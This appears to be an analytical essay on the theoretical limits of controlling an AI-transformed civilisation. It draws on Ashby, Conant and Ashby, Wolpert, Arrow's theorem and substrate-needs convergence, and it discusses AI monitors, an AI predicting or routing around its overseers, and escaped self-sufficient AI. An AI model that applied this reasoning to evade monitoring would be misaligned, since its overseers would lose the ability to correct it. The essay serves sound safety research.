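If the operator opens the gate only for rises of 4 metres or more, the water ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres above normal. Eight disturbances and two responses leave four outcomes. No plan can leave fewer, because the operator must use the same gate position for at least four of the storms, and storms that meet the same gate position always end at different levels. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes. Only a gate with eight positions could return the water to normal after every storm.

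The proof needs different storms to end differently when the gate position is the same. A spillway, which drains off any water more than 1 metre above normal, breaks this condition. Storms of 1 metre and 7 metres then both end at 1 metre with the gate shut, so only two outcomes remain and the operator has nothing to do. *The Law of Requisite Variety* allows for such effects, known as buffering, with an extra term:

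V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V measures variety in bits, so eight possibilities are 3 bits and two are 1 bit. E is the set of outcomes, D the disturbances, R the responses, and K the variety that buffering removes. Without the spillway, the reservoir's outcomes have 3 − 1 = 2 bits of variety. With the spillway and no operator, they have 3 − 0 − 2 = 1 bit.

The law also counts outcomes regardless of whether they are acceptable. If the town accepts any level from normal to 3 metres above it, all four of the operator's outcomes are fine and two gate positions are enough. More generally, the number of responses must be at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of acceptable outcomes. A civilisation might face a trillion possible disturbances, but if half a trillion outcomes are acceptable, the law requires only two responses, though a given two might still be the wrong ones. Requisite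 variety is therefore a serious obstacle to planning a civilisation in detail, but a much smaller one to keeping it out of a few terrible states.

Many small controllers can also do together what one central controller cannot. A million thermostats can easily adjust the heating in a million homes every minute, which no central office could do by sending each home its own orders. Separate controllers can still miss harms that arise between systems, as in the fishery, and there are far more pairs of systems than systems. A thousand AI agents form 499,500 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion.

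Readers of Ashby disagree about how much the law achieves. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* calls it a very simple theorem with truly profound consequences, while Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options. Both descriptions fit the reservoir example. The counting argument can't fail when its condition holds, but whether different storms lead to different outcomes depends on the dam, which an engineer can change.

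### Whether a controller must contain a model

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, appear to set a much higher standard. If a government needed a complete model of its society, the model would have to include the government and the model it was using, and so on without end. A finite controller can't even have a separate internal state for every state of a larger system that contains it. If the controller has 10 bits of memory and the rest of the system has 1,000, theController has 2^10 possible states and the whole system has 2^1,010.

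What Conant and Ashby prove is much weaker than their title. One of their examples is an airport, where the control tower's instructions and the state of the aircraft together determine the outcome. They define success as making the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more numerous and more evenly spread.

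Suppose that in one situation the tower sometimes gives one instruction and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. The tower could then lower the entropy by more often giving the instruction that leads to the more common outcome, so it was not doing as well as possible. The best tower therefore varies its instructions only when the choice does not affect the outcome. It can stop varying them even then without doing any worse, which leaves a fixed rule that assigns one instruction to each state of the system. The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators follows such a rule.

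Here, "being a model" only means having such a rule. A thermostat qualifies because it responds differently to cold and warm rooms. A device that always does the same thing also qualifies, if no other behavior would work better. The definition of success is odd too, because a control tower that made every plane crash would have an entropy of zero and so count as fully successful.

*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* criticizes the original paper for making misleading claims and not clearly stating what it shows. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* calls the claim that a good regulator must model its system false if modeling means reconstructing the system's variables or structure from information about them. The best regulator behaves as if it had worked out the system's state and then chosen an action, but it need not contain such a reconstruction. In *A "good regulator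 theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point to many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. They offer a different theorem, in which an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having a model.

A government that is part of the society it governs therefore does not need a complete replica of that society. It can respond the same way to billions of different situations, just as the reservoir operator responds the same way to every rise of 4 metres or more.

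Conant and Ashby also point out that a controller that reacts only to errors can never remove them all, because an error has to occur before it can act. They contrast this with a cow standing in a stream of ice-cold air. Nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its body produces heat before its blood cools, so its blood actually gets warmer. This point matters more for catastrophic risks than their previous one. A thermostat can wait for a room to cool, but a civilisation can't correct an extinction after it happens, so its controllers need information about what could cause one.

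### What a bit of information can do

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much such information is worth. They distinguish closed-loop control, in which the controller observes the system before acting, from open-loop control, in which it acts without looking. Their main result is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy a controller achieves by observing, ΔH_open is the largest reduction it could achieve without observing, and I(X;C) is the number of bits it learns about the system. Each bit it learns therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what it could have removed without observing.

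For example, suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the controller may either turn it over or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't improve on a 50 per cent chance of heads. Looking provides one bit, which is enough to get heads every time. The reservoir also meets the bound exactly. If all eight storms are equally likely, the operator needs to know only whether the rise is 4 metres or more, and uses that one bit to reduce the entropy from 3 bits to 2.

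Some systems generate disorder of their own, so their controllers have to keep gathering information. Touchette and Lloyd use a chaotic equation in which small uncertainties grow at every step. If the uncertainty doubles each time, the controller must gain at least one bit of information per step to stop it from growing. A controller that started with an uncertainty of one part in a million and then stopped observing would have almost no information about the system's state after 20 steps. A society in which AI made events faster or less predictable would similarly need more monitoring.

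The first term on the right of the formula offers a way around this. If the controller could melt the coin down and stamp heads on both sides, it wouldn't need to look. Touchette and Lloyd call such actions dissipative, because they send many different starting states to the same end state. Cutting the power to a data centre stops every program inside it, whatever the programs were doing. Blunt measures such as shutdowns and bans therefore require much less information than supervision, but people lose whatever the programs were doing for them.

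*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes the bound as applying to a single closed-loop action, with separate results for repeated ones. The bound also concerns disorder, which is not the same as danger. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control, which is true if the controller has to hold a system close to one state. But if most states are safe, a system can be very disorderly and still stay within the safe set. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, they compare a controller to a communication channel that carries a system from its initial state to a target state, so somebody must already have chosen the target.

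### Popper's regress

None of these results depends on whether the controller is inside the system it controls. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that complete control of society is logically impossible because the controller is part of society. *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (Marcuse, 1959), a critical review of the book, quotes the main step, which is that each new control of social relations creates "a host of new social relations to be controlled." For example, a state that hires inspectors to watch every business also creates relations between inspectors and businesses, between inspectors and their managers, and among the inspectors. Hiring more people to control those relations creates still more relations, so the task never ends.

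The argument works against the goal Popper had in mind. He was criticising "holists", who in his account wanted to treat society as a whole, and he distinguished two meanings of "whole". The word can mean the features that make something an organised structure rather than a heap, or it can mean every property of a thing and every relation among its parts. Popper rejected only the attempt to study or control a whole in the second sense.

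The global version requires only that the world stay within G, and most new relations can't move the world outside G. For example, two inspectors who become friends have formed a new social relation, but nobody needs to control it unless they start taking bribes together.

Whether the regress stops then depends on how many new controls each control needs. Suppose 1,000 laboratories need inspection. One inspector can cover ten laboratories, one supervisor can cover ten inspectors, and one director can cover ten supervisors. The system needs 100 inspectors, 10 supervisors and 1 director, or 111 people in all. If each control creates a need for r further controls on average, then N initial controls lead to a total of

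N × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …).

This comes to N/(1 − r) if r is less than 1, and grows without limit if r is 1 or more. With 100 inspectors and an r of one tenth, the total is about 111. If every inspector needed their own auditor, and every auditor needed another, r would be 1 and Popper would be right.

Some controls, such as a dam's spillway, need almost no further control. Someone should check the spillway for cracks, but nobody can bribe it or collude with it. Other controls apply to the people who enforce them, as when a speed limit also binds the police.

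Somebody still has to control the director. The state can leave the director unchecked and accept the risk, or it can close the chain of control into a loop. In a democracy, for example, a minister might be able to dismiss the director, and voters, including people who work in the laboratories, can remove the minister. A loop doesn't require an endless series of new controllers, because it reuses people already in the chain. Popper's conclusion follows only if such loops can't work.

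### Devices that predict one another

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert proved that some loops can't work perfectly. He defines a device by its setup and its conclusion, which is always yes or no. The setup includes the question the device has to answer and any information or program it receives. A device can infer a fact about the world if, for every yes-or-no question about that fact, it has a setup that guarantees the right answer.

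Wolpert's first theorem is that no two devices can infer each other if every setup of one is possible alongside every setup of the other. To see why, suppose an AI and its monitor could each infer the other's conclusion, where A is the AI's conclusion and M is the monitor's.

1. The monitor has a setup for the question "Will the AI conclude yes?" With this setup, M = A.
2. The AI has a setup for the question "Will the monitor conclude no?" With this setup, A is the opposite of M.
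3. The setups are independent, so both can occur together.
4. M would then equal A and also be the opposite of A, which is impossible.

At least one of the devices must therefore be fallible. A single device can't infer its own conclusion either, because it has no correct answer to the question "Will you answer no?" The argument resembles the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, but Wolpert's result doesn't depend on the limits of computers or on particular laws of physics. It holds even if someone loads the correct answer into the device beforehand.

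Wolpert extends the result to control. In his definition, a device controls something only if it can both force any outcome and infer which outcome it has forced. Control therefore requires inference, so no device can control itself, and no two devices that are set up independently can control each other.

This rules out the loop of voters, minister and director only if every combination of their setups is possible. In that case, no loop of any length can exist in which each device infers the next. If the devices are independent only in pairs, a loop of three is possible, because fixing the setups of two can limit the setup of the third. The loop in a democracy also requires much less than inference, since voters can vote a minister out without predicting everything the minister will do.

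The theorem is about guarantees, but Wolpert also calculates how accurate two devices can be without one. In his example, each device has two equally likely setups, chosen independently. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is always right, the product of their accuracies can't exceed 1/4. Both can reach 1/2 by always being right about one of the two questions and guessing at the other, which makes each right 75 per cent of the time on average. In this case, if one device is always right, the other can do no better than guessing.

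If an AI could infallibly predict its overseers, they therefore could not infallibly predict it, as long as neither could restrict how the other was set up. But the theorem allows one-way prediction. A universe can contain one device that is free of the others and can infer each of them, though perhaps not all at the same time. Wolpert jokingly calls a related set of results a "monotheism theorem". A singleton could be such a device, but it couldn't infer or control its own conclusions.

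The limits are stricter for a device that can also emulate every other device. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates the result that no two devices can emulate each other, whether or not they are independent. Since a physical device at a later time counts as a separate copy of itself, Wolpert concludes that it could emulate every other device only for a moment and would have to be infinite.

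These limits do not prevent a civilisation from answering the particular questions it cares about. Wolpert says they are unavoidable but often irrelevant, because people usually want to know a specified set of facts rather than everything. For any single fact, some possible device can infer it. A device cannot answer questions whose correct answers depend in certain ways on the answer it gives.

A prediction can affect what it predicts and still be right. Wolpert rejects an earlier claim to the contrary and points out that engineers already handle this kind of feedback. Suppose a central bank knows that publishing an inflation forecast of f per cent will lead to inflation of 1 + 0.5f per cent. If it publishes a forecast of 2 per cent, inflation will be 2 per cent. No forecast can be right, however, if the public always does the opposite of what the bank predicts. A controller inside society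 cannot rely on its predictions if an opponent can see them and make them false, which is one reason to keep some monitoring secret from the AIs it covers.

### The hashiness model

Forrest Landry, who separately argues that long-run selection would defeat any control over self-sufficient AI, developed another argument about size in conversations with the researcher Anders Sandberg. *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability* describes the plan and calls for mathematicians to join the work. The model treats an AI as a Boolean function, which takes a string of 0s and 1s and returns another. The function's complexity is the number of simple logic gates needed to build it. Its "hashiness" is how thoroughly it mixes its inputs, named after hash functions, which scramble data so that changing one bit of the input alters about half the bits of the output. Landry and Sandberg want to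 know when it becomes impossible for a simpler function, the controller, to keep the AI's outputs acceptable.

Mixing alone does not make control impossible. Suppose an AI reads 20 bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1s and 0 otherwise, and only 0 is acceptable. Changing any single bit changes the output. But a controller that reads the first 19 bits and sets the last can always get a 0, and it needs only 18 gates to compute that bit. If it can't read one of the 19, it will be right only half the time, however many gates it has. In this example, control depends on what the controller can observe, as in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem.

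A function that truly scrambles its inputs is harder to control, because running it may be the only way to find out what it will do. If half of all outputs are acceptable, a controller that tries one setting after another needs two tries on average. Each try takes as much computation as the AI, so a simpler controller would need a sealed copy of the AI to experiment on.

A judge that only checks outputs, like the one for the insulin pump, could avoid the problem. The judge's size would depend on how hard bad outputs are to recognise. Supporters of the model reply that a real AI's outputs include all its effects on its surroundings. They expect the possible interactions between the AI's parts and the world to multiply faster than any controller's ability to detect, model and correct them. This claim most needs proof, because a model that simply assumes harmful effects outgrow the controller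 would reach the intended conclusion without supporting it.

Nobody outside the project can yet check such a proof. The call for mathematicians mentions five conversations between Landry and Sandberg and provides transcripts of three. *Limits to Control*, a wiki page about the wider field, lists posts up to August 2025 but no finished paper on the model. The public material consists of a research plan, some of the reasoning behind it and an invitation to help construct the theorem, so the model can't yet settle the dispute over whether Landry's work counts as proof.

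### Complex networks that are easy to control

Research on living cells suggests that complexity alone does not make a system impossible to control. A human cell has tens of thousands of genes that switch one another on and off, but biologists have turned one type of cell into another by forcing fewer than a dozen of them to be active. In *The basis of easy controllability in Boolean networks*, Borriello and Daniels (2021) investigated why so few genes are enough.

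Borriello and Daniels studied 49 published models of biological processes, each a network of 5 to 73 nodes. Each node is either on or off, and at each step a fixed rule sets its state based on the other nodes. Since a network has finitely many states, it eventually settles into a fixed state or a repeating cycle, known as an attractor. In a model of gene activity, the attractors may correspond to types of cell. For each attractor, Borriello and Daniels looked for the smallest set of nodes that an experimenter could hold at constant values to bring the network there from any starting point.

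For example, a network of two genes that each switch the other off can settle with only the first gene on or only the second on. If both genes change at the same moment, they can also switch on and off together forever. Holding the first gene on switches the second off, whatever state the network started in, so controlling one gene is enough to select the attractor with only the first gene on. Holding genes fixed cannot select the cycle, because both genes keep changing in it.

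In the 49 models, the average number of nodes that had to be held was close to log₂ r, where r is the number of attractors, because holding one node typically rules out about half of the remaining attractors. The size of the network made little difference. A network with 100 attractors would need about seven of its nodes held, whether it had 70 nodes or 20,000. Most of the random networks that Borriello and Daniels generated followed the same pattern.

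This is direct evidence against any argument that a system can't be controlled because it has too many parts. A network of 73 nodes has about 10^22 possible states, but a controller doesn't need a response to each one, because the network's own dynamics bring nearly all of them to a few end states. In Ashby's terms, the network supplies a great deal of buffering.

Borriello and Daniels describe two kinds of exception. One is an artificial, geometry-based arrangement of attractors in which selecting one end state out of a million could require holding about 1,000 nodes instead of 20. The other arose in some random networks in which active nodes strongly tended to activate others. The state with every node off was stable, but almost any disturbance moved the network away from it permanently. To bring the network back, a controller had to hold all or most of its nodes.

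The second exception is the more worrying one for a civilisation. A few well-chosen interventions might keep a world safe if it tends to return to safety after small disturbances. But if even one escaped AI would start a steady move away from safety, people might have to control nearly everything. Landry argues from long-run selection that a world with self-sufficient AI is of this unstable kind. People can't tell which kind of world they would face from the number of AIs, since the networks that were hard to control had no more parts than the others.

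The biological method can only take a network to end states that it already has, so it can't create a safe state where none exists. Finding the smallest set of nodes to hold is also NP-hard, and in the worst case no known method is expected to be faster than checking every set. Unlike genes, a capable AI might resist control by working out which nodes people are holding and finding routes around them.

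Above all, the experimenter is outside the network, so nothing that happens among the genes can change which nodes the experimenter holds fixed or which type of cell the experimenter wants. A government that tried to hold a few crucial parts of society in place, such as the supply of advanced chips, would depend on that society for its money, information and staff. It would also need to know which end state it was aiming for, and its idea of a good one could change as society changed.

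## Whether a civilisation has a goal to be controlled toward

Every controller needs a target. The owner of a thermostat sets one by turning the dial, and a family that disagrees about the temperature can settle on a figure in the middle. A society deciding what to do about AI faces more complicated options, and a vote may not give it a consistent answer.

### A vote with no winner

Imagine a society that can race to build the most capable AI, regulate AI while development continues, or pause development. Its citizens fall into three groups.

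| Share of citizens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Race | Regulate | Pause |
| 45% | Regulate | Pause | Race |
| 25% | Pause | Race | Regulate |

The last group wants a full stop or, failing that, open competition. Its members might think that regulation would protect the biggest companies without removing the danger.

Race beats regulate by 55 to 45, regulate beats pause by 75 to 25, and pause beats race by 70 to 30. Every option therefore loses to another by a majority, although each citizen's ranking is consistent. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle. A government that always switched to a policy the majority preferred to the current one would go from race to pause to regulate and back to race, without end.

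A parliament could stop after two votes, but then their order would decide the result. If it first chose between race and regulate and then put the winner against pause, pause would win. Starting with regulate against pause would lead to race, and starting with pause against race would lead to regulate.

The cycle disappears if the third group ranks regulate above race, because regulate then beats both of the others. The three policies would lie on a line from race to pause, and everyone would like a policy less the further it was from their favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black proved that majority voting then gives a consistent ranking, apart from possible ties, which is why the family can agree on a temperature. Morreau (2025) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no arrangement of the options makes the preferences in Condorcet's cycle single-peaked.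 This is because every option in the cycle is somebody's last choice, and with single-peaked preferences nobody ranks the middle option last.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting method can't fully solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists the conditions he wanted a method of combining rankings to meet:

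- Unrestricted domain: the method works for any pattern of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of any two options in the result depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences always prevail.

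With three or more options, no method meets all five.

A method called the Borda count violates independence, the least familiar condition, but meets the other four. With three options, it gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Among 100 citizens divided as in the table, regulate gets 120 points, pause 95 and race 85. If the 45 citizens who like regulate best move pause from second place to last, race rises to 130 points and overtakes regulate, although nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better.

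The cycle is also central to one proof of Arrow's theorem. A group is decisive if society ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the group does. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive. We can divide any decisive group with at least two members in two, and give the rankings in the table to the first part, the second part and everyone else.

1. Both parts prefer regulate to pause, so society does too.
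2. If society also ranks regulate above race, the second part has prevailed against everybody else.
3. If not, race is at least level with regulate and therefore above pause, so the first part has prevailed against everybody else.
4. By a further argument from independence and weak Pareto, a part that prevails alone on one pair of options is decisive on every pair.

Any decisive group therefore contains a smaller one, and repeating the division eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

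According to lecture slides published by ICMS, a mathematics centre in Edinburgh, Arrow saw the social ranking as a contingency plan for what people should try second if their first choice proves impossible. He was not claiming that society has a mind with preferences of its own. Anyone steering a civilisation would need this kind of contingency plan, because the best future might be out of reach.

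### Training one AI on many people's judgements

Developers already combine people's preferences when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the AI to produce answers that score well. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied Arrow's theorem to this process and concluded that no voting rule can align an AI with everyone while respecting democratic norms. He recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build AIs for particular groups of users.

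The theorem rules out a perfect method, but it doesn't prevent a developer from using a reasonable one, just as it doesn't prevent countries from holding elections. Mishra's second recommendation does little for the global version, because separate AIs for people who want to race and people who want to pause would serve each group faithfully but leave the society's policy unsettled.

Mishra also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that giving two people control over their own private affairs can conflict with weak Pareto. In Sen's example, a prude and a libertine consider who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each controls his own reading, the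 collective ranking must put nobody reading above the prude reading, and the libertine reading above nobody reading. But both prefer the prude reading to the libertine reading, so weak Pareto completes a cycle. Mishra's own example, about statements on a political party, doesn't produce this contradiction, because one evaluator's ranking satisfies every condition Mishra sets. Sen's theorem still holds, but the conflict arises only when people care about each other's private choices.

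*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more specific fault in RLHF. The paper studies reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and proves that the standard way of choosing the weights can override a unanimous preference. In its counterexample, two answers are nearly identical, and everyone prefers the one with slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. But people disagree about four other answers, and the weights that best fit all the comparisons emphasise the first feature so much that the unanimous favourite gets the lower score.

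This is a fault in one method, and Ge and colleagues designed another that avoids it. It never overrules a unanimous preference, and it reproduces the majority's ranking whenever that ranking is consistent and the reward model can represent it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that violates these two conditions less often than standard training, including on data with Condorcet cycles.

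If a reward model can give every answer any score, standard training does respect unanimity. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that such training then ranks answers as the Borda count would, so adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of others. They also describe the maximal lottery, which deals with cycles by picking an option at random, with the odds set so that no alternative would beat the lottery on average in a majority vote. In the example, the odds are 50 per cent for race, 40 per cent for regulate and 10 per cent for pause. A chatbot that answers the same question a million times could reasonably vary its answers like this, but a civilisation may get only one chance to decide whether to race, and few people would want to make that decision at random.

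### When one person's values form a cycle

Even a single operator may lack a consistent target. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) notes that Arrow's constraints may not apply to AI systems, and relies instead on population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people. One of the theorems it uses, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, leads to a cycle of four worlds. In the version below, a life worth living scores above zero, and a superb life scores 100.

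1. World A has a billion people at 90. World B has the same people at 91, plus a vast number of others at 1. B seems no worse than A, because the original people gain and the extra lives are worth living.
2. World C has as many people as B, all at 2. C seems at least as good as B, because it is equal and nearly everyone is better off.
3. World D has as many people as C, all at 3, so D is better than C.
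4. But A seems at least as good as D, because no number of barely worthwhile lives could outweigh a billion excellent ones.

The first three steps make D better than A, which contradicts the fourth.

Eckersley concludes that an AI making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a complete, certain ranking of outcomes. It could instead assign probabilities to different rankings, and ask a person when no option is clearly best. This can't fully remove the conflict, because any consistent ranking violates at least one of the four judgements. The probabilities of violating them therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one must be 1/4 or more. For a cycle of n steps, at least one must be 1/n or more.

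The operator of an insulin pump can ignore all this because the pump never has to compare populations, but an AI tasked with bringing about the best possible future would have to, even if it served only one person.

### Values that change under AI's influence

A target can also change after people have agreed on it. Großmann notes that views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have changed within decades, and argues that AI may itself cause such changes. People who use AI constantly might gradually become more willing to let it act on its own. He uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI's actions change the values by which people later judge it.

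For example, people might want to make 90 per cent of certain decisions themselves when AI leaves them only 30 per cent. Suppose that each year developers close half the gap by giving decisions back, while people get used to the situation and lower the share they want by a tenth of the gap. The two shares eventually meet at 80 per cent. If developers instead close a tenth of the gap each year and people lower the share they want by half of it, the shares meet at 40 per cent. People end up with the share they want in both cases, so a survey of their satisfaction would give the same result.

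Großmann does not estimate the size of this effect. A society could guard against it by fixing its values in advance, but a society that had done so in 1700 might still be protecting slavery. The danger also depends on the target. AI is unlikely to persuade most people that they don't mind dying, but it could well make them content with less influence. Gradual disempowerment is therefore especially hard to guard against if the safe set depends on how much influence people say they want.

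### Agreeing on a process instead

The philosopher Iason Gabriel thinks that AI can have a legitimate target even if people never agree about values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argued that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral differences, not to discover the true ones. In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling develop this idea into the view that the right target is whatever principles a fair process produces. They argue that following users' intentions, or being helpful, honest and harmless, gives an AI too little guidance when many parties are involved, and that neither standard justifies the AI's behaviour to the other people it affects.

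Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested one such process in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants who chose a principle for an AI without knowing what position they would occupy were more likely than those who knew their position to choose one that put the worst-off first, and more likely to endorse such a principle on reflection. The process changed people's choices, but the researchers had selected it, and other people might not accept it as the fair one.

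Großmann finds this approach more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but replies that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. Arrow's theorem partly supports him. If the process has to turn every pattern of rankings into a social ranking, it can't meet all the other conditions, so people must decide which one to give up. In the example, each of the three groups could also work out which voting order would suit it.

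Moving the problem can still make it easier. People regularly accept election results they dislike because they accepted the rules beforehand. But this works within countries whose citizens mostly recognise the same institutions, and few people would recognise any existing body as entitled to choose the world's future. An AI might also fail to follow the principles people chose. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), agreement on a procedure does not remove the other sources of misalignment.

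In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov suggest relying less on agreement in advance and more on accountability afterwards. People accept many contested decisions by public health officials because elected bodies oversee the officials and the officials give reasons that others can challenge. A society could correct AI in the same way, one decision at a time and without ever writing down a complete goal, but only if the AI's mistakes leave somebody able to complain.

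### Targets that need no ranking

Arrow's theorem applies when people must build a full ranking of three or more options from individual rankings alone, and must allow for every possible pattern of preferences. Choosing only a winner does not avoid the problem, because a similar theorem covers that case, as Conitzer and colleagues note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024).

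The rankings leave out how strongly people hold their preferences, and this information can help break the cycle. If the people who want a pause fear for their lives, and those who want to race hope for cheaper software, many observers would choose the pause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen thought a planner could be justified in using comparable measurements of people's welfare, while Arrow held that such comparisons have no meaning.

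Avoiding a few outcomes requires much less. Each citizen could say which outcomes are unacceptable, and the society could exclude any outcome that 90 per cent of them reject. This rule treats everyone equally, and it can't produce a cycle because it judges each outcome separately. It gives up weak Pareto, because if everyone accepts two futures but prefers the first, the rule still treats them as equally good. That would be a serious defect in a plan for reaching the best future, but it does not matter for a controller whose only task is to keep the world within the safe set.

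Human extinction would surely be on the list of excluded outcomes, even if a few people disagreed. But people who all want to survive can still disagree about how much risk to accept, and so about which policy to adopt. Because levels of risk can be ordered from low to high, preferences about them may well be single-peaked. If 30 per cent of citizens want a limit of 0.01 per cent per century, 45 per cent want 0.1 and 25 per cent want 1, the middle figure then beats each of the others in a majority vote. Cycles can return once people also have to decide which benefits and freedoms to give up to meet the limit.

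Großmann objects that a focus on catastrophes assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, even though small changes in a complex society can combine in ways nobody foresees. This is a serious problem for detecting danger, but it does not show that a civilisation has no goal, because people can agree that they want to avoid extinction without knowing what might cause it.

The lack of a shared goal is therefore a strong objection to steering a civilisation toward the best possible future, or to building one AI that fully serves everybody's values. It is a weak objection to the more modest global version that Turchin and colleagues describe, which only requires the world to stay free of AI catastrophe. To argue that this version has no solution, one would have to show why a civilisation would leave the safe set even though almost all its members wanted to stay in it.

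## The argument that long-run selection defeats any control

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that a civilisation with sufficiently advanced AI would leave the safe set regardless of what its members or its AIs wanted. Landry, a systems theorist, developed the argument, and Ellen, whom he mentored, has published many explanations of it. They call it substrate-needs convergence, a substrate being the material a system consists of. They claim that machinery that can maintain itself will drift toward the conditions its hardware needs, and that those conditions will kill people. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, the only way to be safe from such AI is not to build it.

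### The argument step by step

Ellen gives the fullest accounts of the argument in *The Control Problem* (2023) and *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* (2025). The argument can be reduced to five premises and a conclusion.

1. AI becomes self-sufficient. It runs its own mines, power stations and chip factories, and no longer needs people to maintain it.
2. Its parts wear out, so it has to keep making new ones, and the new ones vary. Its software also varies, because it keeps learning.
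3. Variants whose effects help them to survive or multiply become more common.
4. The conditions that help hardware to survive and multiply are mostly lethal to people.
5. No control system can detect and correct all of these effects indefinitely.
6. The harmful effects that escape correction therefore build up until nobody is left alive.

The first premise is hard to meet. A company that had automated its entire supply chain would meet it, but a language model in a data centre maintained by human engineers does not. In 2025 Ellen did not expect AI that meets it within the next few years, and mentioned Igor Krawczuk's argument that companies may never build it because the supply chains would cost too much, a firm can't lay off machines in a downturn, and people cope better with surprises.

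Ellen illustrates the fourth premise with temperature. Factories melt silicon at more than 1,400 degrees, and finished chips run best when they are very cold, while a human body needs surroundings close to room temperature.

"Safe" here means only that AI does not wipe out humanity, which is close to the lowest of Turchin and colleagues' five levels of safety. Ellen chooses this weak standard because, if nobody can guarantee survival, there is no need to ask about anything better. "Long term" means infinite time in theory, and decades to centuries in practice.

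Ellen also separates two conclusions. The weaker one, uncontainability, is that nobody can establish a sound guarantee that the risk of extinction stays below some acceptable limit. The stronger one, convergence, is that the chance of extinction approaches certainty as time passes. A world could be uncontainable in this sense and still avoid extinction, because uncontainability concerns only what people can establish.

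Both claims concern the global version of the control problem. Ellen contrasts a user's control over a product with the control that would prevent a spreading technology from causing harm worldwide over the long term. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (Petillo 2024), a summary that Ellen helped to edit, assumes that the AI starts out aligned. In terms of the earlier definition, the claim is that z leaves G even if every x_i begins inside its safe set S_i. No machine has to plan this. Ellen compares the process to the evolution of feathers, which began as hair-like growths on small dinosaurs that had no goal of flying.

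### A small model of selection and correction

A little arithmetic shows how much work the fifth premise has to do. Suppose some parts of the machinery carry a harmful variant that lets them multiply slightly faster than the rest. Let s be the variant's growth advantage per generation, and let c be the share of its copies that controllers find and remove in each generation. While the variant is rare, each generation multiplies its share of all the parts by

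(1 + s)(1 − c).

The variant spreads only if this number is greater than 1. If the advantage is 1 per cent and controllers remove 1 per cent of the copies, the number is 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999, so the variant very slowly dies out. In general, if the advantage is s, controllers have to remove more than s/(1 + s) of the copies to make the variant die out. If the variant would otherwise double its share every generation, they have to remove more than half of the copies.

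Controllers can keep the variant rare without eliminating it. If they remove 2 per cent of its copies in each generation, and it arises afresh in one part in a million, its share settles at about 98 parts in a million.

Controllers don't have to be quick, either. A variant that starts in one part in a billion and has a 1 per cent advantage will spread to about 21 parts in a million after 1,000 generations without detection. If controllers then learn to recognise it and remove 10 per cent of the copies per generation, it will be back to one in a billion about 105 generations later. But if they never learn to recognise it, it will reach half of the parts about 2,080 generations after it started, or 40 years if a generation lasts a week.

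So evolution can happen without defeating control. The argument works only if at least one lethal variant stays undetected until it is too late, or outgrows every correction. Showing that control is impossible, rather than risky, requires showing that this would happen under every control system anyone could build.

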